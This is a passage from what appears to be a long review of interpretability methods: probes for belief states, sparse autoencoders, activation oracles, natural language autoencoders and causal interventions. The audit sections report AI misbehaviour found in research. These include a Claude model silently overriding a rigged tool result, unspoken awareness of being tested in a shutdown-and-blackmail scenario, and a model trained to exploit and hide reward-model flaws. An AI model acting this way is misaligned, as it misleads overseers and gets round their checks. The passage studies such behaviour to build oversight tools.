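| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering gave consistent results. Moving along the loop from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day. These experiments show that the curve affects the output, but they are weaker evidence about beliefs because the model was uncertain about its answer to a sum, not about a hidden state of the world.

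The method also needs labelled examples to find the curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a way to learn the curve from unlabelled activations. *Curveball Steering* (2026) builds curved paths with a polynomial form of principal component analysis (a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most).

### Ordinary language

Stories and articles have no known hidden process, so researchers need a substitute for the correct belief. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used the model's own answers. They stopped Llama-3.1-8B after each sentence of a short story and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's activations when it read the story without the question. On new stories, the typical error was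 0.09 with ratings rescaled to 0–1.

The model therefore tracks a story's mood before anyone asks about it. Adding a direction for sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The effect of one emotion's direction on another's rating had a correlation of 0.65 with the distance between the two emotions in the space of the model's ratings. Steering with the probes' directions at a single layer had little effect because later layers corrected the change, so the researchers had to alter seven layers at once.

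It's less clear that these ratings measure beliefs. A story has no true level of sadness to be uncertain about, so a rating of 6 is closer to a judgement than a probability. The researchers also chose the six emotions in advance. When they tested a set of unrelated concepts, the probes' error was only slightly higher, at 0.11, so accurate decoding was not limited to related concepts.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) combines natural-looking text with a known belief. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it in one of eight unrelated directions at a time, taken from a sparse autoencoder. The directions acted as the states of a hidden variable, arranged in a ring. At each token, the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a much smaller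 transformer, the "student", on the text alone.

Because the process was known, Jerpelea could calculate the belief of an ideal observer who knew the rules of the ring and how each state affected the writing. A linear map from the student's activations to this belief had an R² of 0.49. The map's most likely state was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer.

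Much of this success didn't depend on the ring. Another student learned from text with the same eight states, except that each change could lead to any of the other seven. On the original documents it reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. Recent words are often enough to recognise the current state. Jerpelea attributes only the difference between the two students, about 0.08 in R², to knowledge of the ring. In support of this, the two did equally well before the first change of state in a document, when knowing the ring doesn't help.

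The ring also affected how the student represented the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and found that the averages formed a ring in the right order. But text in one state always comes next to text in a neighbouring state, so leftover traces of the previous state could produce a ring by themselves. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only text from before the first change of state. The ring disappeared from the two main dimensions, but a fainter one remained in another plane. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight states around a ring, the true order fitted best, but it did not stand out in the control students. Jerpelea did not test whether changing these representations changes what the student writes.

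In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B without deciding in advance what they should be about. Levinson grouped features from one layer whose directions lay close to a shared subspace, then looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as a belief over three or four states would. Thirteen groups met this criterion.

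The shape alone proves little, because a few ordinary features that are active in different contexts can also produce a triangle. Levinson's main test was whether a point's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Three groups passed on examples near the corners, where one state dominates, and four passed on examples in the interior. Two groups passed on both, so five of the 13 passed on at least one. In the clearest case, the average R² near the corners rose from 0.54 to 0.61.

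For comparison, Levinson also grouped features at random, and three of these groups looked enough like a triangle or tetrahedron to be tested. According to the main text, none passed, and a table of the results shows all three failing clearly, with p-values of 1.00. The table's caption mentions a random group that passed on the interior examples, but this appears to be a mistake.

Even so, three failed random groups are a weak control. If random groups passed as often as the real ones, all three would still fail about 23% of the time. Two of the random groups also contained 47 and 51 features, while no real group had more than 26. The larger groups were more likely to include one very good feature, which made their test harder to pass.

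Steering didn't settle the question either. Levinson pushed the activations towards different corners and had another model judge whether the text changed as expected. The highest-scoring real group, whose corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, scored 0.42. Most of the other real groups scored no better than the random ones, which scored up to 0.36. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and doesn't claim to have confirmed that any group is a belief.

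### Frontier models

The largest model in any of these experiments has about nine billion parameters, and the clearest results come from much smaller ones. There is still some reason to expect belief states in frontier models, because they predict text very well, and a network that predicts well has to distinguish situations that lead to different futures.

Limited space also favors storing beliefs separately. Twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, far too many for a residual stream to hold a probability for each, but twenty separate probabilities fit easily. The experiments with five hidden processes suggest that transformers tend to store beliefs separately anyway. Separate storage would make individual beliefs easier to find, but it could lose the connections between them. In a detective story, for example, evidence against the butler should make the gardener less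 likely to be guilty, and two separate probabilities can't represent that link.

It's also unclear how well large models maintain beliefs while they act. *Theory of Space* (2026) tested this by having models explore a space they could see only in part and write down a map as they went. The models sometimes recorded something correctly and later overwrote or forgot it, and the errors spread to the rest of the map. These maps are part of the models' output, so the activations might have held more accurate beliefs than the maps did. But the results are a reason not to assume that a capable agent carries a stable belief from one step to the next.

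This is hard to check directly, mainly because nobody has a list of the world states a coding agent might need to track, such as which tests will fail or what the user really wants. Without that list, researchers can't calculate the correct belief and may not know which beliefs to look for.

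## How can activations be described when nobody knows what to look for?

A probe can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer database because it mistook a live system for a test copy. A probe for what the user wants would not show this mistake, and probably nobody would have trained a probe for it. Researchers have therefore built tools that describe activations without a person first specifying what to look for.

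### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder converts the input into a code, and its decoder converts the code back. A sparse autoencoder does this with activations, using a code that has more entries than the activation but consists mostly of zeros. In the standard version, the encoder turns an activation h into a code c, and the decoder turns c into a reconstruction ĥ:

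c = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dc + d

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants e and d to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ cᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, penalizes every non-zero entry of the code, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each entry has its own column in D, a direction of fixed length in activation space. Because the code is sparse, the reconstruction is a sum of a few of these directions. Researchers treat the directions as the network's features and use this decomposition to try to undo superposition.

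Training produces feature directions but doesn't name them, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, write down what they have in common, and check whether that label predicts where else the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can pass this check by describing something that merely correlates with what the feature represents. For example, if most of the strongest examples are French contracts, "French" and "legal" could both pass.

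The sparsity term can also merge features. In the 120° layout, suppose that f₁ marks French text and f₂ marks legal text. A French contract activates both at full strength, so h = f₁ + f₂ = (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with the directions f₁ and f₂ reconstructs this exactly, using two entries of 1, with a penalty of 2λ. If it has a spare entry, it can also learn the direction (0.5, 0.87), which reconstructs h just as accurately with a penalty of only λ. Training therefore tends to produce a single feature for French legal text, and the "French" feature stays inactive on French contracts, so a search for French text that relied on it would miss them.

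Similar gaps occur in real models. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a feature for words starting with "S" that failed to activate on "short", because a feature for that word had absorbed the information. Features can also split. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers found that one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. The features found therefore depend partly on choices such as the autoencoder's size, and a concept that is rare in the autoencoder's training text may get no feature.

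Laboratories now treat sparse autoencoders as one tool among several. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving them lower priority, after ordinary linear probes outperformed them at detecting harmful requests. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, describes a growing view that researchers should keep using such tools but judge them by measurable results on safety tasks. Anthropic still uses sparse features in its audits, usually alongside other methods.

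### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers written questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from a copy of the model under study. They write a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" after a few placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, they add an activation v to the oracle's own residual-stream vector h, after scaling v to the same length:

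h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then continues as usual and writes an answer. Its training data contained about a million examples:

- About 600,000 asked it to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.
- Some asked a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether a statement in it was true.
- Others asked about a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot. For example, the oracle had to name the assistant's tone.

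The oracle could then answer some new kinds of questions. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had not been trained on activations from models with secrets. On another set of models, which followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

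Researchers can also ask an oracle about a model's beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and repeats it with the options reversed, in case the oracle tends to choose the last one.

But researchers can't train an oracle on such questions in the ordinary way, because that requires known correct answers. They can look up the next word of a text or the contents of a system prompt, but not what a model believes. Newer training data is also limited to questions with known answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used questions about users for 37.5% of its oracle's training, predicting nearby text for another 37.5%, and predicting what the model would write for the rest. An oracle's answer about a belief therefore relies on skills it learned from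 easier questions.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested whether those skills carry over. They found that 49% of an oracle's answers about a model's reasoning were too vague to be useful. When they asked the oracle to predict the answers to sums, it kept giving 10 and 12, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

Their most direct test used pairs of maths problems, one complete and one with a necessary number missing. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the model's reasoning about either version. The words were identical, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified the missing information. This suggests that it was mostly reconstructing the nearby words and answering from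 those, which the researchers call text inversion. But it did detect some things that the text didn't show. For example, when they steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the output.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the poor performance to the scoring. The original oracle from Karvonen and colleagues often answered "no" whatever the question, so its accuracy on one task was only 0.50. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct than when it wasn't, and its AUROC was 0.83. The scoring doesn't explain all of the earlier results, because Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own test for answers swayed by the user's opinion.

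Better training data made the oracle's answers more specific, but they still often included made-up details. Asking the same question several times helps filter these out. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

An oracle may also share the faults of the model it examines. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* (2026) reports that oracles trained from a model that already had an unusual habit rarely detected that habit. Developers may not have a copy of the model without the unwanted behaviour, because some such behaviour emerges during the first stage of training.

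### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs neither a question nor a correct answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, keep the idea of an autoencoder but replace the code with English text. The system has two parts, both adapted from the model under study:

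- The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description, z, of four or five short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector, AR(z), which should match the original activation.

Both parts learn to minimise the average reconstruction loss,

‖h − AR(z)‖²

The results are easier to compare as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

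where h̄ is the average activation. A system that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The verbaliser has only ever received words, so it can't do anything useful with activations at first. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4.

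The second stage uses no summaries. At each step, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation and the reconstructor predicts the activation from each. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, as a probe does. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a choice of words and the loss therefore doesn't change smoothly with its weights. The reward is −‖h − AR(z)‖², so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the warm start. This stage raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

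Because nobody asks a question, the text can include something unexpected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an unprompted observation is stronger evidence than a prompted one. If an oracle is asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian, it may take "Russian" from the question and build a plausible answer around it.

### Why the text need not be true

The loss compares two vectors and never checks the text between them. Take any one-to-one code π that turns each text into a different text. If the verbaliser writes π(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor decodes it before reading, then

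AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z)

and every reconstruction stays the same. The two parts could write "right" whenever the tiger agent's belief favoured the left, and the loss would not change. This is the freedom to choose coordinates again, with words in place of numbers. Only the warm start and the style penalty favour ordinary English. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

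Anthropic's researchers looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, though the descriptions could still be false.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They ran the usual training, then repeated it with a warm start in which Claude had to make false statements about each text.

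| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Claims true of the text, before | Claims true of the text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one wrote almost nothing true. This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and that word carries much of the information in the activation. When Zhang and Turner trained a system using only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, it reached 0.67. Reinforcement learning made the descriptions less accurate in the normal run, too.

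Training did remove content that didn't help the reconstructor at all. When "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every summary, reinforcement learning eliminated the sentence within 100 steps. To help the reconstructor tell one activation from another, a sentence has to vary with the text, but it doesn't have to be true.

Šekrst and Geld explain the problem as a difference between identifying a state and explaining it. For example, a state might be described as occurring with words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to recover the activation, so the second could be wrong about what the state does without affecting the score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites further evidence that descriptions mostly identify the input. One model's reconstructor could still use descriptions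 written by another model's verbaliser, with some loss of accuracy, which would be surprising if the descriptions mainly reported workings specific to one model.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The method has nevertheless led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026, sometimes answered English messages in another language. One reply was in Russian, and the only apparent hint of Russian was the word "vodka". But the descriptions mentioned Russian well before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model would later switch to and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

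The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found malformed examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. This finding doesn't depend on whether the tool's descriptions were accurate.

In another case, the model had to solve a sum by running code, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how sparse features influence a particular output, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch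 rather than planned to deceive.

### Signs that the model suspected a test

The audit's most important question was whether the model recognised safety tests without saying so, because a model might behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it, and it learns something it could use to blackmail him. In a run where it did not blackmail him, its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but a description of the model's activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

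To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate for ordinary conversations was below 1%. It exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output.

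These numbers depend on an arbitrary rule, which counts a response after one hit in 50, so they are not probabilities that the model assigned to being in a test. In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model expressed openly. The researchers acknowledge that they have no ground truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They could only change things that should affect the belief. Measured awareness generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away.

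Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to the same changes. Anthropic partly addressed this by measuring awareness in real conversations it had flagged as harmful. These resemble safety tests in subject matter, but measured awareness was low in them too. The state could still represent style. Researchers could test that with genuine requests that look artificial, and with natural-looking tests that contain a clear factual clue that they are tests.

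In a separate experiment, Anthropic knew the answer in advance because it had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model behaved oddly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI auditor had to find the single motive behind this behaviour. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model, an example of the coverage gaps described earlier.

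However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its text about reward models may have come partly from information stored in its own weights rather than from the activation. Such text can still help an auditor, but it is weaker evidence of what the model was representing at that moment.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

Researchers call invented details in these descriptions confabulations. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, but only 28% of claims about people, places or other named things, and 24% of claims about finer details. A description might be correct that a text is about Korean historical records, but include a source that isn't in the text.

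Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues retrained the method on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). In the four systems Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name but included three different names, all wrong.

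A second model could use the same descriptions alone to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. In the tiger game, a description of this quality might be right that the agent was weighing which door was safe, but give the wrong door.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. When all vectors have length 1, the lowest expected loss is

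2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the possible activations. Here the four directions cancel out, so μ is zero and the loss is 2. A true sentence that ruled out up and down would leave left and right, which also cancel, so the loss would still be 2. The sentence halves the possibilities but earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, so that ruling out possibilities helps it to remove the noise. This limited the growth in confabulation and kept much of the gain in useful information, but it still doesn't reward truth directly.

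Two rules of thumb help readers judge which claims in a description are true. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and removing a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the second pattern is too noisy to settle individual cases. The researchers tested both rules only on claims about the input text, which anyone can check. They have no comparable evidence for claims about what the model believes or intends.

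### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations, then someone to label the features | A list of active features and their strengths | Misses rare concepts, splits or merges others, and may have misleading labels |
| Activation oracle | Activations paired with questions that have known answers | A written answer to a chosen question | Gives vague or invented answers, or guesses from nearby text |
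| Natural language autoencoder | Many activations, summaries for the warm start, and reinforcement learning | A few paragraphs of unprompted description | Invents details, may describe the input instead of the model's reasoning, and costs a lot to run |

A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A coding agent's transcript can easily be longer than that. A sparse autoencoder needs only a few matrix operations per activation.

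Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that nobody had implanted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. For many such cases, they gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The agent could use one of the three methods to examine the model's activations.

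None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate. They sometimes revealed something useful, such as a memorised association, but misled the agent about as often. Their outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's text explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

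## How can an internal state be shown to cause an action?

To test whether a belief led to an action, researchers change the belief inside the network while it runs and check whether the action changes as they predicted. Neither a probe nor a written description shows this causal link.

### The logic of an intervention

Suppose a network playing the tiger game has one step left. It has heard the tiger twice on the left and is about to open the right-hand door. A researcher has found a direction in its activations that seems to encode its belief. The test has four steps:

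1. Decode the state, which here gives a belief of 0.97.
2. Change it, by moving the activation along the direction until the probe reads 0.85.
3. Predict the new action. At 0.85, opening the door is worth −6.5, so the network should listen.
4. Repeat the test with control changes, such as random vectors of the same length.

The controls matter because a large enough change in almost any direction can disrupt a network, and a disrupted network might listen by accident.

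A good test also includes a case where the action should stay the same. If the penalty for meeting the tiger is 20 instead of 100, opening the door at a belief of 0.85 has an expected reward of 5.5, so the network should still open it after the change. A direction that only made listening more likely could fail this test.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes information, usually by setting part of an activation to zero or to its average value. If the agent then acts differently, the network was probably relying on something in that part. But zero isn't always neutral. If the network stores the logarithm of the odds that the tiger is on the left, which is 3.47 after two sounds from the left, then setting it to zero changes the belief to 0.50, and the network listens. If it stores the probability that the tiger is on the left, zero means certainty that the tiger is on the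 right, and the network opens the left-hand door. Ablation can also miss a cause, because a network with two copies of a belief may act normally after losing one.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher doesn't need to know what the copied numbers mean, only how the two runs differ. If the action changes, the patched place carries information about that difference. Choosing the runs carefully can also show what kind of information it carries. For example, a researcher could copy an activation from a run with a belief of 0.85 and a penalty of 12 into a run with a belief of 0.97 and a penalty of 100. Opening the door is worth 6.7 in both runs, so if the patched place holds only this value, the network still opens the door. If it holds only the belief, the network combines 0.85 with its own penalty of 100 and listens instead.

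Steering lets a researcher vary the strength of the change, and it doesn't need a second run. It shows that a direction can affect the action, but not that the network normally uses it. For example, a vector added just before the output could directly raise the score for listening, which would change the action whatever belief the network encoded.

### Two ways to be misled

An intervention can push activations to values they never normally take. If the network stores the belief as a probability, adding 0.5 to 0.97 gives 1.47, which is not a possible probability. The next layer then calculates that opening the door is worth 61.7, although the reward is only 10. The network's next action is therefore poor evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Steering Llama's activations in a straight line caused a subtler version of this problem, because it made the model much less certain as well as changing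 its estimate.

Several accounts can also fit the same network. Suppose a network has only played games in which listening is 85% accurate. One researcher thinks it holds a belief of 0.97. Another thinks it counts sounds and has counted two more on the left than on the right. Each difference in counts corresponds to exactly one belief, so changing one changes the other, and both researchers predict the same result for every intervention. Games with a different accuracy could distinguish the two accounts, but the network may never have learned to play them.

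### An agent that plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies the whole test to a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

The network learned from reward, without being given a model of how moves change the board. It is recurrent and has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

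They guessed that an agent that plans would keep track of two things for each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers come from watching how the agent plays the rest of the level.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these answers from the 32 numbers for one square. Each probe has only 160 parameters, 32 weights for each of the five answers. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. They also tried probes that took a block of nine squares as input.

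The table gives average F1 scores, calculated from the paper's results for each of the five answers. An F1 score is high only if the probe finds most cases of an answer and is usually right when it predicts that answer. Because the scores are averaged over all five answers, a probe can't score well by always predicting "never".

| What the probe predicts | Squares it sees | Score on the second layer | Score on the raw board |
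|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step | 9 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because one square of the board rarely shows where a distant box will go. But the probe on the activations also used only one square's numbers, and could only take weighted sums of them. Those sums aren't enough to compute a route, so the network must already have brought information about the rest of the board into that square's activations.

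When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths often grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some early plans sent two boxes to the same target, and the agent corrected them within a few updates. The agent found another route when the researchers built a wall across the planned one, but it sometimes kept to its old route when they removed a wall to open a shorter one.

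These are selected examples, but a more systematic test supports them. In one set of levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor with another box at the end. The agent solved at least half of these levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, but at 14 squares it reached that rate only after the researchers made it stand still for three steps, which gave it nine extra updates. A plan that grows backward a few squares at a time would produce this pattern.

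### Changing the plan

To change a plan, the researchers used the probes' own weights. Let g be the 32 numbers for one square and wₖ the probe's weights for answer k. They replaced g with

g′ = g + wₖ

which raises the probe's score for k. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For the controls, they used the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

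| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent. Their success also varied widely between the five sets, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. The 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is therefore much weaker evidence than the 80.6% in the third. In the examples the researchers show, the decoded plan changed along with the agent's moves.

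The interventions also succeeded less often when the researchers scaled the vectors up too far. Changing extra squares on the long route helped weak interventions but harmed strong ones. Bush and colleagues attribute this to activations leaving their normal range.

Making an agent take a worse route is less convincing than making it play better, because damage alone could cause the worse route. The researchers therefore tested 200 levels with a blocked corridor, none of which the agent could solve without extra thinking time. Adding one or two of the right directions to its plan let it solve levels it otherwise failed. The choice of layer still mattered. Changing only the box's direction in the second layer worked no better than using a random vector, even though the box's direction was easiest to decode there.

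### Which parts of the explanation come back

The explanation of the tiger agent's choice combined a belief, a set of values, a comparison and a counterfactual. The Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so it has no hidden world state to be unsure about. The probes instead decode a prediction, for example that a certain box will move right from a certain square. This prediction takes the place of the belief in the explanation. The interventions supply the counterfactual that the agent would have taken the long route if it had not expected to use the short one. The probes don't show how the agent valued the two routes or compared them.

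Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, supply some of what is missing. They studied another network of the same design, which has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They found that 59 of these channels directly store planned moves. For example, one channel is active wherever a box will move right. When they stopped these 59 channels from carrying information between moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tested 37 randomly chosen planning channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

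They then traced how the network's weights build a plan. Some weights extend a path by one square, in the direction that the corresponding move would take a box. Others put negative values at walls, and these spread back along a path and erase it. The network had therefore learned part of a transition model, the function T of a POMDP, without being given one. From this account, the researchers predicted that strengthening the path-extending weights would keep longer paths stable. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, but after they multiplied those weights by 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level.

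The network also compares routes. When two paths leave the same square in different directions, the stronger path suppresses the weaker one. Both paths stayed active when the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression.

Surprisingly, the agent's activations don't represent a route's length, even though the agent loses 0.1 reward with every move and a shorter route is therefore worth more. The shorter path usually wins because it connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this fact to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. Saying that the agent chooses short routes because it values them more would predict most of its choices correctly but be wrong about how it makes them.

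Taufeeque and colleagues also say that the earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They chose alternative moves and measured how often each kind of intervention made the agent take them. For the agent's own movement, changing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using probes worked 20.7% of the time. For boxes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, so the probes came close to the real mechanism there.

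In a 2024 study summarised in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the chess network Leela Chess Zero represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns. They patched individual squares and found that the squares where future moves would land had unusually large effects on the choice of move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated these tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", and argues that learned habits can override its look-ahead. If so, a researcher could find a real plan in a network, show that it affects the output, and still predict the wrong move.

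### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could write a line of verse without any plan and look for a rhyme only at the last word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They used attribution graphs, which they build in four steps:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP blocks from features that are mostly inactive. Theirs had 30 million features.
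2. Run it on one prompt, keeping the original model's attention patterns fixed and adding correction terms wherever the two networks differ.
3. Calculate how much each active feature directly raises or lowers later features and the possible next words.
4. Remove the weak connections, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

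The experiment on the original model is essential because the graph describes a substitute for that model. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another, and its correction terms have no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a poem, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. These features also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

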